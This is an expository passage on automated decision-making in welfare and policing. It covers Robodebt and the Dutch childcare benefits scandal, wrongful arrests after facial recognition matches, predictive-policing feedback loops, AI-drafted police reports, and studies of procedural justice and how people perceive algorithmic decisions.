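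In 2020 the government cut the debts to zero, promised victims refunds and settled a class action for a further A$112 million without admitting liability. Holmes later advised against a general compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, according to SBS. Her inquiry could not award compensation, but it had uncovered new evidence of what officials knew. That evidence gave claimants a much stronger case, and lawyers used it to challenge the 2020 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

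### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case combined a learning system with an unusually harsh rule. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a family that had received 10,000 euros but could not prove it had paid a small contribution of its own might have to return all of it.

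From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the model had selected each one. They could examine the family's papers, but they had no way to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

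Matthias's argument fits this model better than it fits Robodebt, because the model learned from examples and its users could not see how it produced its scores. But people chose to include nationality and decided that a family should lose its entire benefit over a small error, and a more predictable model would not have changed either choice.

The forums failed differently in the two countries. Australian tribunal members objected to averaging, but the department kept using it. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019, so parents who appealed before then reached a forum that applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority.

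In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the following month. But an election was already due in March, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. Bovens had described such immunity as usual in Europe, with Norway, Denmark and Ireland as exceptions. The data protection authority did fine the tax authority 2.75 million euros, but the tax authority paid with public money.

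### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, cite Robodebt in arguing that governments must never leave some decisions to software. Their "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can spell out in advance. The argument has four steps:

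1. Such a decision is legitimate only if someone accountable makes it, meaning someone whom others can punish, remove or overrule.
2. People can inspect a program's logs and audit its results, but the program cannot bear responsibility.
3. The chain of authority must therefore end with a human decision-maker. A second program that checks the first only makes the chain longer.
4. So a person must take part in the act of deciding, however good the software is.

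In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Better machines might weaken that argument without affecting the argument about accountability. Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. They think improvement adds to the danger, because the more often a system is right, the less reason officials have to question it, and deferring to it amounts to delegating the decision.

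The premises support only a weaker conclusion, because institutions can also be accountable. Bovens's actor may be an organisation, and Engin and colleagues write of "a human agent or institution" that bears responsibility. Suppose a city lets software issue speeding fines. The fines are coercive, but if the city hears appeals, refunds wrong fines and has to defend its error rate before a court and a council, it is accountable to drivers. The need for accountability means that a person or institution must answer for each fine, but it does not establish that an official must decide each one.

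Engin and colleagues come close to accepting this for harms that appear only across many decisions, such as those of content moderation. For such harms, they ask for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and can correct it, rather than a person involved in every decision.

They could reply that institutions have a poor record of answering for their decisions. Taxpayers funded the compensation for Robodebt, and some of the officials had left before anyone could discipline them. That is a good reason to make named officials answer for a system before it starts, including for its legal basis and expected errors, but a weaker reason to have a person review each decision. As Engin and colleagues point out, the Australian government gradually removed human review of Robodebt's notices. But the averaging rule was at fault, so clerks required to apply it would have confirmed the same false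 debts, and having them sign every notice would mainly have added more people to blame.

The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the harm is irreversible. An agency can refund a false debt with interest, but it cannot undo the deportation of someone whose own government then tortures him. Holding the agency to account afterwards is too late for him, so a person should check the decision before it takes effect. But this argument works only if that person is likely to catch the software's mistakes, and the fact that she can bear responsibility is not evidence that she is.

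## Policing: machine matches, forecasts and drafted reports

Police officers must have legal grounds before they act, because an innocent person cannot get back time spent in jail. In the United States, an officer may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion. Detroit's police manual defines such suspicion as specific facts, and reasonable inferences from them, that would convince an ordinarily prudent person "that criminality is at hand", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). An arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe that the particular person committed a crime.

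A police officer must suspect an individual, not just a neighbourhood or a type of person, and must be able to state her reasons in court. Software can now suggest whom to suspect, where to patrol and what to write in the report.

### From a photograph to an arrest

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for faces in a database of images such as arrest photographs, and ranks the closest candidates. An examiner reviews the candidates and may pass one name to the detective as a lead. Before asking for a warrant, the detective should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone locations, fingerprints, bank records or work shifts.

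The closest candidate can look convincing even when the culprit is not in the database. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports that, in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the leading algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should find when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent. If police ran 1,000 searches at those rates and the culprit was in the database in 400 of them, the software would find about 396 culprits. In the other 600 searches, it would return an innocent person about twice if it showed only matches above a strict threshold, but all 600 times if it always showed the closest face.

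Police who have only a poor-quality image may prefer a list of possible matches to no answer. Robert Dillon alleges in a lawsuit that a Florida system listed him as a possible match for grainy footage from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

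Detectives often follow a match with a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at the suspect's photograph among those of people known to be innocent. The lineup may add little evidence, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses ordinarily pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time and an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

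Jalil Richardson went to jail after a match and a lineup. Facial recognition software rated him an 85 per cent match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor, but Reason could identify only one other investigative step, the lineup.

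A detective who compares the two photographs himself is also judging only the resemblance that produced the match. Police in Maryland made this comparison for Kimberlee Williams, whose name they had received through a bank investigator. She spent six months in jail, although Yu and Wessler report that her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds.

Independent evidence also catches mistakes that better software would not. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes another Jacksonville case, in which the software correctly identified the man in photographs that someone had sent to an undercover officer posing as a child. But the sender was an impostor who had taken the photographs from the internet. Police arrested the man in the photographs, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

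### How often police skip the independent evidence

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) reviewed 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people on a facial recognition match alone, often against their own policies, according to a summary by Slashdot. The Post described eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). One reason for this disparity may be that American police arrest Black people more often for minor crimes, so their photographs are more likely to be in the database.

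At least 16 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition were known in the United States by September 2026, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026). An error rate can't be calculated from this figure, because there is no national count of searches and some people never learn that software identified them. Williams did not find out for years. Montgomery County police had not mentioned facial recognition when they sought charges against her, according to The Washington Post's *'That wasn't me'*.

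Some officers have trusted a match over better evidence, which is a strong form of automation bias. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the licensing department and arrested him, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that an arrest based on a match needed corroboration and that he had none.

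Other officers have treated a match as only a lead. Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, over the nearly six months she spent in jail for bank thefts about 1,200 miles from her home. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. If that is right, the two departments used their discretion differently in response to the same software output.

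### Detroit's rules and the Kentucky ruling

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shoplifting he had not committed. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The settlement, which does not admit liability, includes these terms:

- Police may use facial recognition only for certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting case would no longer qualify.
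- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match before a detective receives it.
- Detectives need independent evidence before they show a witness a lineup, and a match plus a lineup is not enough for an arrest.
- A report on the match, including any flaws in the probe image, must accompany a request for a warrant.
- The police must audit earlier arrests that followed a match, going back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

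Requiring independent evidence is probably the strongest of these protections. Three people who sign off on a match all look at the same two faces, so a close resemblance can fool all three. Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list of wrongful arrests includes three from Detroit between 2019 and 2023 and none there since the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the protections work, because such cases can take years to become public. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law, and more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

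Disclosure matters because a judge cannot question a match that she does not know about. In a criminal complaint over a forged cheque, detective Ryan Kilmer of Florence, Kentucky, wrote that he had found a suspect's photograph using "investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The suspect, Alain Vizcay Osorio, was working in Nebraska when someone presented the cheque in Kentucky. Under Florence's own policy, a match cannot establish probable cause without further investigation.

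In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective, for now, the immunity that often protects American officials from paying damages themselves. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Kilmer can still contest the facts.

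Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure, only partly fits these officers. If the allegations are true, Kilmer could have checked where Osorio was and chose not to, so blaming him is fair. In Reno, blaming only the officer would overlook the people who had made such arrests normal. He telephoned his sergeant about the conflicting identity documents, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest. The department had no written policy on casino matches.

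### What British police gain, and the rules they may get

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. A retrospective search compares a stored image with arrest photographs, much as in the American cases. Live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera and alerts officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist.

The police have a serious case for using software to identify suspects. Between April 2024 and March 2025, London's Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Software made 2,126 of those identifications. Mike Neville, a former Met detective, objects that people made the other 80 per cent and asks why the money does not go to staff. But his figures do not show how many of the 2,126 suspects an officer would have recognised, or how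 long that would have taken.

The Met also says that live cameras led to more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Such totals can include arrests that no match prompted. Police in Suffolk reported four arrests across three operations, but made two during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The government keeps no central record of convictions that followed a live match. Police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight recorded 26 arrests while scanning 406,001 faces, or about one arrest for every 15,600 faces.

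Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that, according to the Home Office, crime around Croydon in London also fell while the Met had fixed cameras there. Without a comparison area, this does not show that the cameras caused the fall.

Whether facial recognition is equally accurate across racial groups depends on which algorithm a police force uses. The researchers writing in The Conversation say the systems now used in Britain are no longer less accurate for non-white faces. However, in August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, raised concerns about demographic differences in the performance of the algorithm used for retrospective searches. The government plans to offer forces a newer algorithm in 2027.

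In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary about 100 miles away. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police, which had run the search, said its officers had themselves compared the images, but admitted in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest.

In April the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy on live facial recognition, finding that the policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology's use. On 4 November the Home Office announced plans for a new law. Officers would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in an area before scanning faces there, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). A new regulator could seek court orders against forces that break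 the rules, and forces would need independent tests for bias.

The rule about areas limits where police may scan crowds, but it would not have helped Choudhury, whose arrest began with a stored image. He needed a rule like Detroit's, which would have required police to find other evidence linking him to the burglary.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police also use software to forecast where crime will happen. Such forecasts usually rely on past records, which partly reflect where officers were looking.

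Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and each patrol discovers five offences a month wherever it goes. Out of habit, the police send six patrols to district A and four to district B. They record 30 offences in A and 20 in B. A program that divides patrols in proportion to the records will send six to A again, and next month's records will seem to confirm the forecast. If the program instead sends eight patrols to whichever district had more records, the police will next record 40 offences in A and 10 in B.

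A small real difference can also grow. Suppose the two districts start with equal patrols, but each patrol discovers six offences a month in A and five in B. If the program divides patrols according to the previous month's records, then after n months

patrols in A / patrols in B = (6/5)ⁿ

After a year the ratio is 8.9, so A has about 90 per cent of the patrols, although offences are only 20 per cent easier to find there.

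In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the problem by running the published algorithm of the company PredPol on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poorer and largely non-white areas where police had made many drug arrests. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would discover 20 per cent more offences wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted crime in those areas with increasing confidence.

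Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), using an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball, put it back and patrol that district. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Over time, the district with even slightly more crime gets nearly all the patrols. They correct for this by ignoring some discoveries, and ignoring more of them where a patrol was more likely. In the first example above, dividing by the number of patrols has a similar effect, giving 5 for both A (30/6) and B (20/4).

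The loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug dealing. It is weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report regardless of where police patrol. But relying on victims' reports can also bias forecasts. In simulations based on a survey of crime victims in Bogotá, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2021) found that forecasts could miss areas where victims were less likely to go to the police.

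Field trials are more reassuring, but they tested something narrower. In Los Angeles, researchers randomly varied whether officers received maps from an algorithm or from human crime analysts. George Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by about 7 per cent on average, although several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol. Analysing the trial later, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. But the analysts also worked from police records, so both sets of maps could have shared a bias. The trial also dealt with burglary and car crime, where the feedback loop should be weakest. A separate trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime.

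Even an accurate map gives no information about a particular person in the area. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself for reasonable suspicion, but that officers may take it into account. A forecast could therefore help justify a stop that the other evidence would not justify alone. If the forecast is based on records from earlier patrols, the person is under suspicion partly because of where officers patrolled in the past.

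Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the advice did not increase their trust. This selective adherence could protect the public when the software is wrong and the officers know better. But it also limits what a corrected forecast can achieve. If a program accounted for past patrols and recommended a district that officers had neglected, they would be least inclined to follow that advice.

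### Reports that officers no longer write first

A police officer's report is often the only official record of an incident, and it affects decisions about probable cause, bail, plea bargains and trial strategy, as Ferguson explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Language models can now draft the report from body camera audio. The officer then fills in a few blanks, edits the text and submits it as her own.

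Police departments mainly hope to save time. The body camera company Axon, which sells the drafting tool Draft One, advertises a Colorado department's statement that it cut report-writing time by 82 per cent, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The Home Office claims that AI will save police in England and Wales six million hours a year across many kinds of paperwork, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026).

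The best evidence on American police reports is *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department. It found that AI did not make report writing faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because it had not saved officers time. Their deputy chief said that the time spent reviewing drafts cut into the savings, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

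In a later experiment on report quality, 92 experienced supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Overall scores did not differ, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). That result could be chance, because they rated six qualities, and with six independent tests there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The AI-assisted reports were rated lower on all six, which makes luck less likely, but the ratings are not independent because the same supervisors gave them all.

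The ACLU concludes that experienced police managers recognised AI reports as a step backwards, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a modest difference. More worryingly, supervisors approved AI-assisted and ordinary reports at the same rate, so their approval would not have filtered out the less accurate ones.

An evaluation in Hertfordshire, England, looked at witness statements that AI had drafted from interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that these statements were less readable than those officers wrote, and that the AI sometimes invented content.

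Even an accurate draft can weaken cross-examination. Suppose an officer searches a car because she saw the driver reach under his seat. Whether she had grounds depends on what she saw before the search, which an audio recording does not capture. If she writes her own report that night, she commits herself to an account that the defence can compare with the video and with her testimony a year later. If the video shows the driver's hands on the wheel throughout, the jury has reason to doubt her memory or her honesty.

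When AI drafts the report from the recording, agreement between the two no longer supports the officer's account. Reading the draft may also change what she remembers. If the report turns out to be wrong, she can say that the software made the mistake and she overlooked it.

Police can answer that reports were never purely from memory, since officers reuse stock phrases and some watch their video before writing. A draft made from the audio may also include remarks favourable to the suspect that a tired or hostile officer would have left out. These are good reasons to check an officer's account against the recording, but she does not need to read the draft before giving that account.

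Since January 2026, a California law called SB 524 has required police to disclose when AI wrote any part of a report and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that she has reviewed it and that the facts are true. Only the official report counts as her statement, but her department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it used.

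Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. If the words about reaching under the seat appear only in the final version, the lawyer can ask the officer when she added them and why. If she changed nothing, the draft may have been right, or she may not have read it carefully.

SB 524 requires departments to keep the software's first draft, but not the officer's own first account. A department could preserve that account by having the officer write or dictate her reasons for the stop before she opens the draft. This would take a few minutes, and departments that bought the software to save time may be reluctant to require it.

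## Procedural justice: how the person decided about is treated

Suppose the police stop two drivers on equally good grounds and find nothing. One officer explains why she stopped the car, listens to the driver and apologises for the delay. Her colleague searches the other car without a word. The second driver can complain about how the officer treated him, even though there were good grounds for the stop. His complaint concerns procedural justice, the fairness of how someone makes a decision rather than of the result.

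The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who pioneered the study of procedural justice in the 1970s, argued that a procedure seems fairer when it gives the people it affects more control. Process control is influence over the evidence, which a litigant has when she chooses her own witnesses, even though the judge alone decides the case. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses "outcome control" to mean the ability to appeal against the result or change it.

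Litigants have reason to want process control because it can help them win. But Lee and colleagues cite research in which people thought an outcome was fairer after giving their opinion, even when it was too late to change the outcome. People seem to value a hearing partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign that the decision-maker takes them seriously.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure. The table shows how an automated decision system can strengthen or weaken a procedure under each rule.

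| Leventhal's rule | What software can add | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across people and over time | One formula for every applicant | An exception for someone whom the formula does not fit |
| Suppression of bias | A calculation without friendships or bad moods | The chance to object to a particular judge, if the bias is in the data |
| Accurate information | A check of more records than an official has time to read | Facts outside the records, such as the gardener's punctual rent |
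| Correctability | A quick recalculation once someone corrects the data | An official who can change the result on the spot |
| Representation of the concerns of those affected | The same questions for everybody | Concerns for which the form has no field |
| Ethicality | No bribes or threats | An official who might refuse to apply a cruel rule |

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, put more weight on what people infer about their standing from an authority's behaviour. In his account, they look for voice (a chance to give their side), neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

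Software can easily offer people voice. A welfare office's website can accept statements from thousands of claimants at any hour and in many languages. But if the gardener describes her nine years of punctual rent in a comment box that neither the model nor a loan officer reads, she has no process control. Neutrality is easier to provide, at least between applicants, although the data and the cut-offs can still favour someone.

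A program never loses its temper, and someone ashamed of her debts may prefer a form to a clerk. But courtesy from an official also shows her that a person with power over her thinks she matters, which a polite template cannot do. *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, reports experiments in which people's concerns about automated decisions included arbitrariness, generalisation and loss of dignity. A claimant can also judge a clerk's motives from the way he behaves. Software has no motives, so she has to judge the people who bought it and set its cut-offs, whom she will probably never meet.

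### Fair procedures and procedures that feel fair

Psychologists usually measure procedural justice by asking people how fair a procedure seemed, which can differ from how fair it was. An asylum applicant may leave a hearing satisfied because the officer listened kindly, even if the officer had already decided to refuse her claim. Anonymous marking protects exam candidates from favouritism, but a candidate who gets back only a number may feel that nobody cared.

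Perceptions of fair treatment still matter, since research by Tyler and others links them to whether people obey the law and cooperate with authorities. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) add that officials may avoid even a beneficial system if they expect the public to distrust it.

### Whether people prefer a human

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each read about one of four kinds of decision and used a five-point scale to rate how acceptable it would be for humans to make it, and how acceptable for an automated system. The table shows the share who found each decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable.

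| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

People significantly preferred human decisions in every scenario except insurance. They wrote that a person can look beyond the numbers, recognise soft skills and show compassion. But they worried about human employees' prejudices, quotas and moods.

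Acceptability is not quite the same as fairness. Fewer than half of the participants accepted decisions about prison sentences and insurance premiums even when a human made them, perhaps because they objected to the purpose of the decisions. The insurance scenario based premiums on the risk of heart disease, and people who object to that would object whether a human or a machine assessed the risk.

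People can also prefer a human decision-maker while believing that a machine would be more impartial. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked about 120 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager decided and one where AI did. Participants rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7 per cent wanted the human to decide. One participant objected that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm", and participants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job.

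In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to choose between a human decision-maker described as preferring certain demographic groups and a program described as having no such preferences. When the human's preferences favoured the participants, 63 per cent chose the human. When they counted against the participants, 19 per cent did, and when participants did not know which way they would go, 37 per cent did. The experiment did not test how people choose between a biased human and biased software.

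In a third experiment, 318 people imagined that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. The share who wanted an AI interviewer was 19.3 per cent when they imagined respect and 41.4 per cent when they imagined being looked down on, so most people still chose a human in both cases.

These choices partly reflect what people think will get them the job. An applicant who picks the human because she hopes to charm him is counting on him not to be impartial.

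In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested how much human involvement a decision needs for people to consider it fair. They asked 1,598 Americans to each rate the fairness of one of four arrangements, from 1 to 7, in three settings: police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees.

| Who decides | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An official who has an algorithm's advice and always does her own analysis | 5.20 |
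| An official alone | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes does her own analysis | 4.84 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The difference between the two middle scores is small enough to be due to chance, so people thought it about as fair for an official to rely mostly on the machine as to do all the work herself. The top arrangement scored well largely because people expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy does not explain why the algorithm alone scored low, because its score stayed low after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for that expectation.

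Accuracy also mattered to participants in the survey by Bosri and colleagues. Some had to choose between a system that favoured one group but was otherwise reasonably accurate and a fairer system that made more mistakes. Between 68 and 80 per cent of them chose the more accurate system, depending on the scenario.

### What reasons and appeals add

Henning and Langenbach, also at the Max Planck Institute, showed official letters to 4,250 people in Germany. The letters concerned a daycare place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister. Some ended with an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. The reasons also varied, and some letters gave none. One version of the daycare refusal said the centres the mother had chosen were full, and another said she could have had a place if she had considered centres further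 away. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
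| The criteria and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People rated human decisions as fairer overall, but giving reasons specific to the case narrowed the gap from more than 0.47 points to about 0.2. The remaining gap was statistically significant only for daycare places. Henning and Langenbach's estimates imply that an automated letter explaining the cause would score about 0.64 points higher than a letter signed by a person but giving no reasons.

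The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, however, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer.

A good explanation does not give the applicant a say. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study led from Delft University of Technology, told 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application always failed. The researchers varied four things:

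- Kim got no explanation, or learned how much each factor counted and what would have led to approval.
- The process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked cases in which the system's confidence was low.
- Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a new person to decide on the existing information.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

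Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, perhaps because participants could not tell whether the employee had ever looked at Kim's application. The purpose of the loan did not change these results.

People thought Kim had little voice even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send new information and −0.65 if a new person would decide. Perhaps the ratings stayed low because Kim could object only after the bank had refused the loan.

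Lee and colleagues went further and let people change the result. In 23 groups, 71 participants used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they kept. They then saw how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for. Finally, they discussed the division and could change it. The explanation raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others', while control over the outcome generally raised them. Every group went through the steps in the same order, so the discussion may have helped as much as the control. Few public offices could let claimants divide the budget among themselves, but an office could let them choose, for example, between a smaller payment now and a larger one later.

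### Why the results differ

The Delft result on human oversight may be compatible with the Max Planck ratings, although the two seem to conflict. An employee who checks only uncertain cases resembles the official who sometimes does her own analysis, and in the Max Planck ratings that official's arrangement scored only 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone. With about 130 people on each side of the comparison, the Delft study was probably too small to detect such a difference.

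The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Suppose that eight out of ten people rate a human decision one point fairer than an automated one, and the other two rate the automated decision three points fairer. If asked which they prefer, 80 per cent would choose the human decision, but its average rating would be only 0.2 points higher. The large majority in the hiring study by Claudy and colleagues is therefore compatible with the small gaps in the Max Planck studies.

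Evidence conflicts on the common explanation that people prefer human decision-makers because the stakes are high. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Araujo and colleagues (2020) in which people judged automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe. In the Delft study, the stakes did not change the effect of oversight. The kind of task may matter more. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees thought human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic ones fairer for simple tasks.

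People also differ in what they expect of a human decision-maker. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. This fits Claudy and colleagues' finding that people turn to software when they expect a human to be biased against them.

People also tend to think a procedure fairer if it gave them what they wanted, an effect called outcome favourability. Everyone in the Delft study read about a refusal, whereas participants in the 2022 Max Planck study did not learn how any case ended. The overall levels of perceived fairness in the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

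Except for the people dividing food, all these participants judged imaginary cases, so they lost nothing when Kim's application failed. Someone whose own bank refuses her may care so much about the result that the procedure hardly matters to her, or she may be much angrier about having no say, and these experiments can't show which. Participants also knew who or what had made the decision, which a real applicant may never find out.

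### Whether an office can manufacture the feeling of fairness

An office could use these findings to raise its ratings without treating anyone more fairly. The phrase "applicable regulations" gives a reader almost no information, since every lawful decision follows them, but it still raised ratings. When a human decided on the university application, the phrase raised them about as much as specific reasons did. People were also as satisfied with an official who mostly relied on the algorithm as with one who did all the work. An office could easily add such a phrase, a signature and a comment box. Binns and colleagues warn about explanations that artificially inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases.

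This could do harm beyond misleading people. Someone who feels that the office treated her fairly has less reason to appeal, and appeals are one of the few ways an office discovers its wrongful refusals. Higher satisfaction could therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected.

People do pay some attention to what an explanation says, though. Specific reasons usually raised ratings much more than the empty phrase did. In the food experiment, the explanation made some people think the division was less fair, presumably because it showed them something they disliked. A good explanation of a bad decision should have this effect.

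An office could test its letters for this by giving some volunteers the gardener's file with a correct refusal letter, and others the same file with a letter based on a mistake, such as six months of missing income. If both groups think the decision is equally fair and nobody finds the mistake, the letters reassure people without informing them.

### Like cases in an unjust society

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that a procedure can be consistent, accurate and popular and still be unfair. They imagine an American mortgage lender whose software predicts defaults accurately and treats applicants with the same risk alike. Three applicants have the same risk. One is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another lives in a district where lenders once refused mortgages because of the residents' race and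 where schools are still underfunded. The third has suffered no such disadvantage.

Their argument against the lender runs roughly as follows:

1. Procedural justice requires treating like cases alike.
2. Whether two cases are alike depends on everything morally relevant about them, which may include more than their predicted risk.
3. In an unjust society, it is relevant whether injustice caused an applicant's risk.
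4. Software that predicts risk does not consider what caused it.
5. Therefore the software treats unlike cases alike, and the procedure is unjust even if every prediction is correct.

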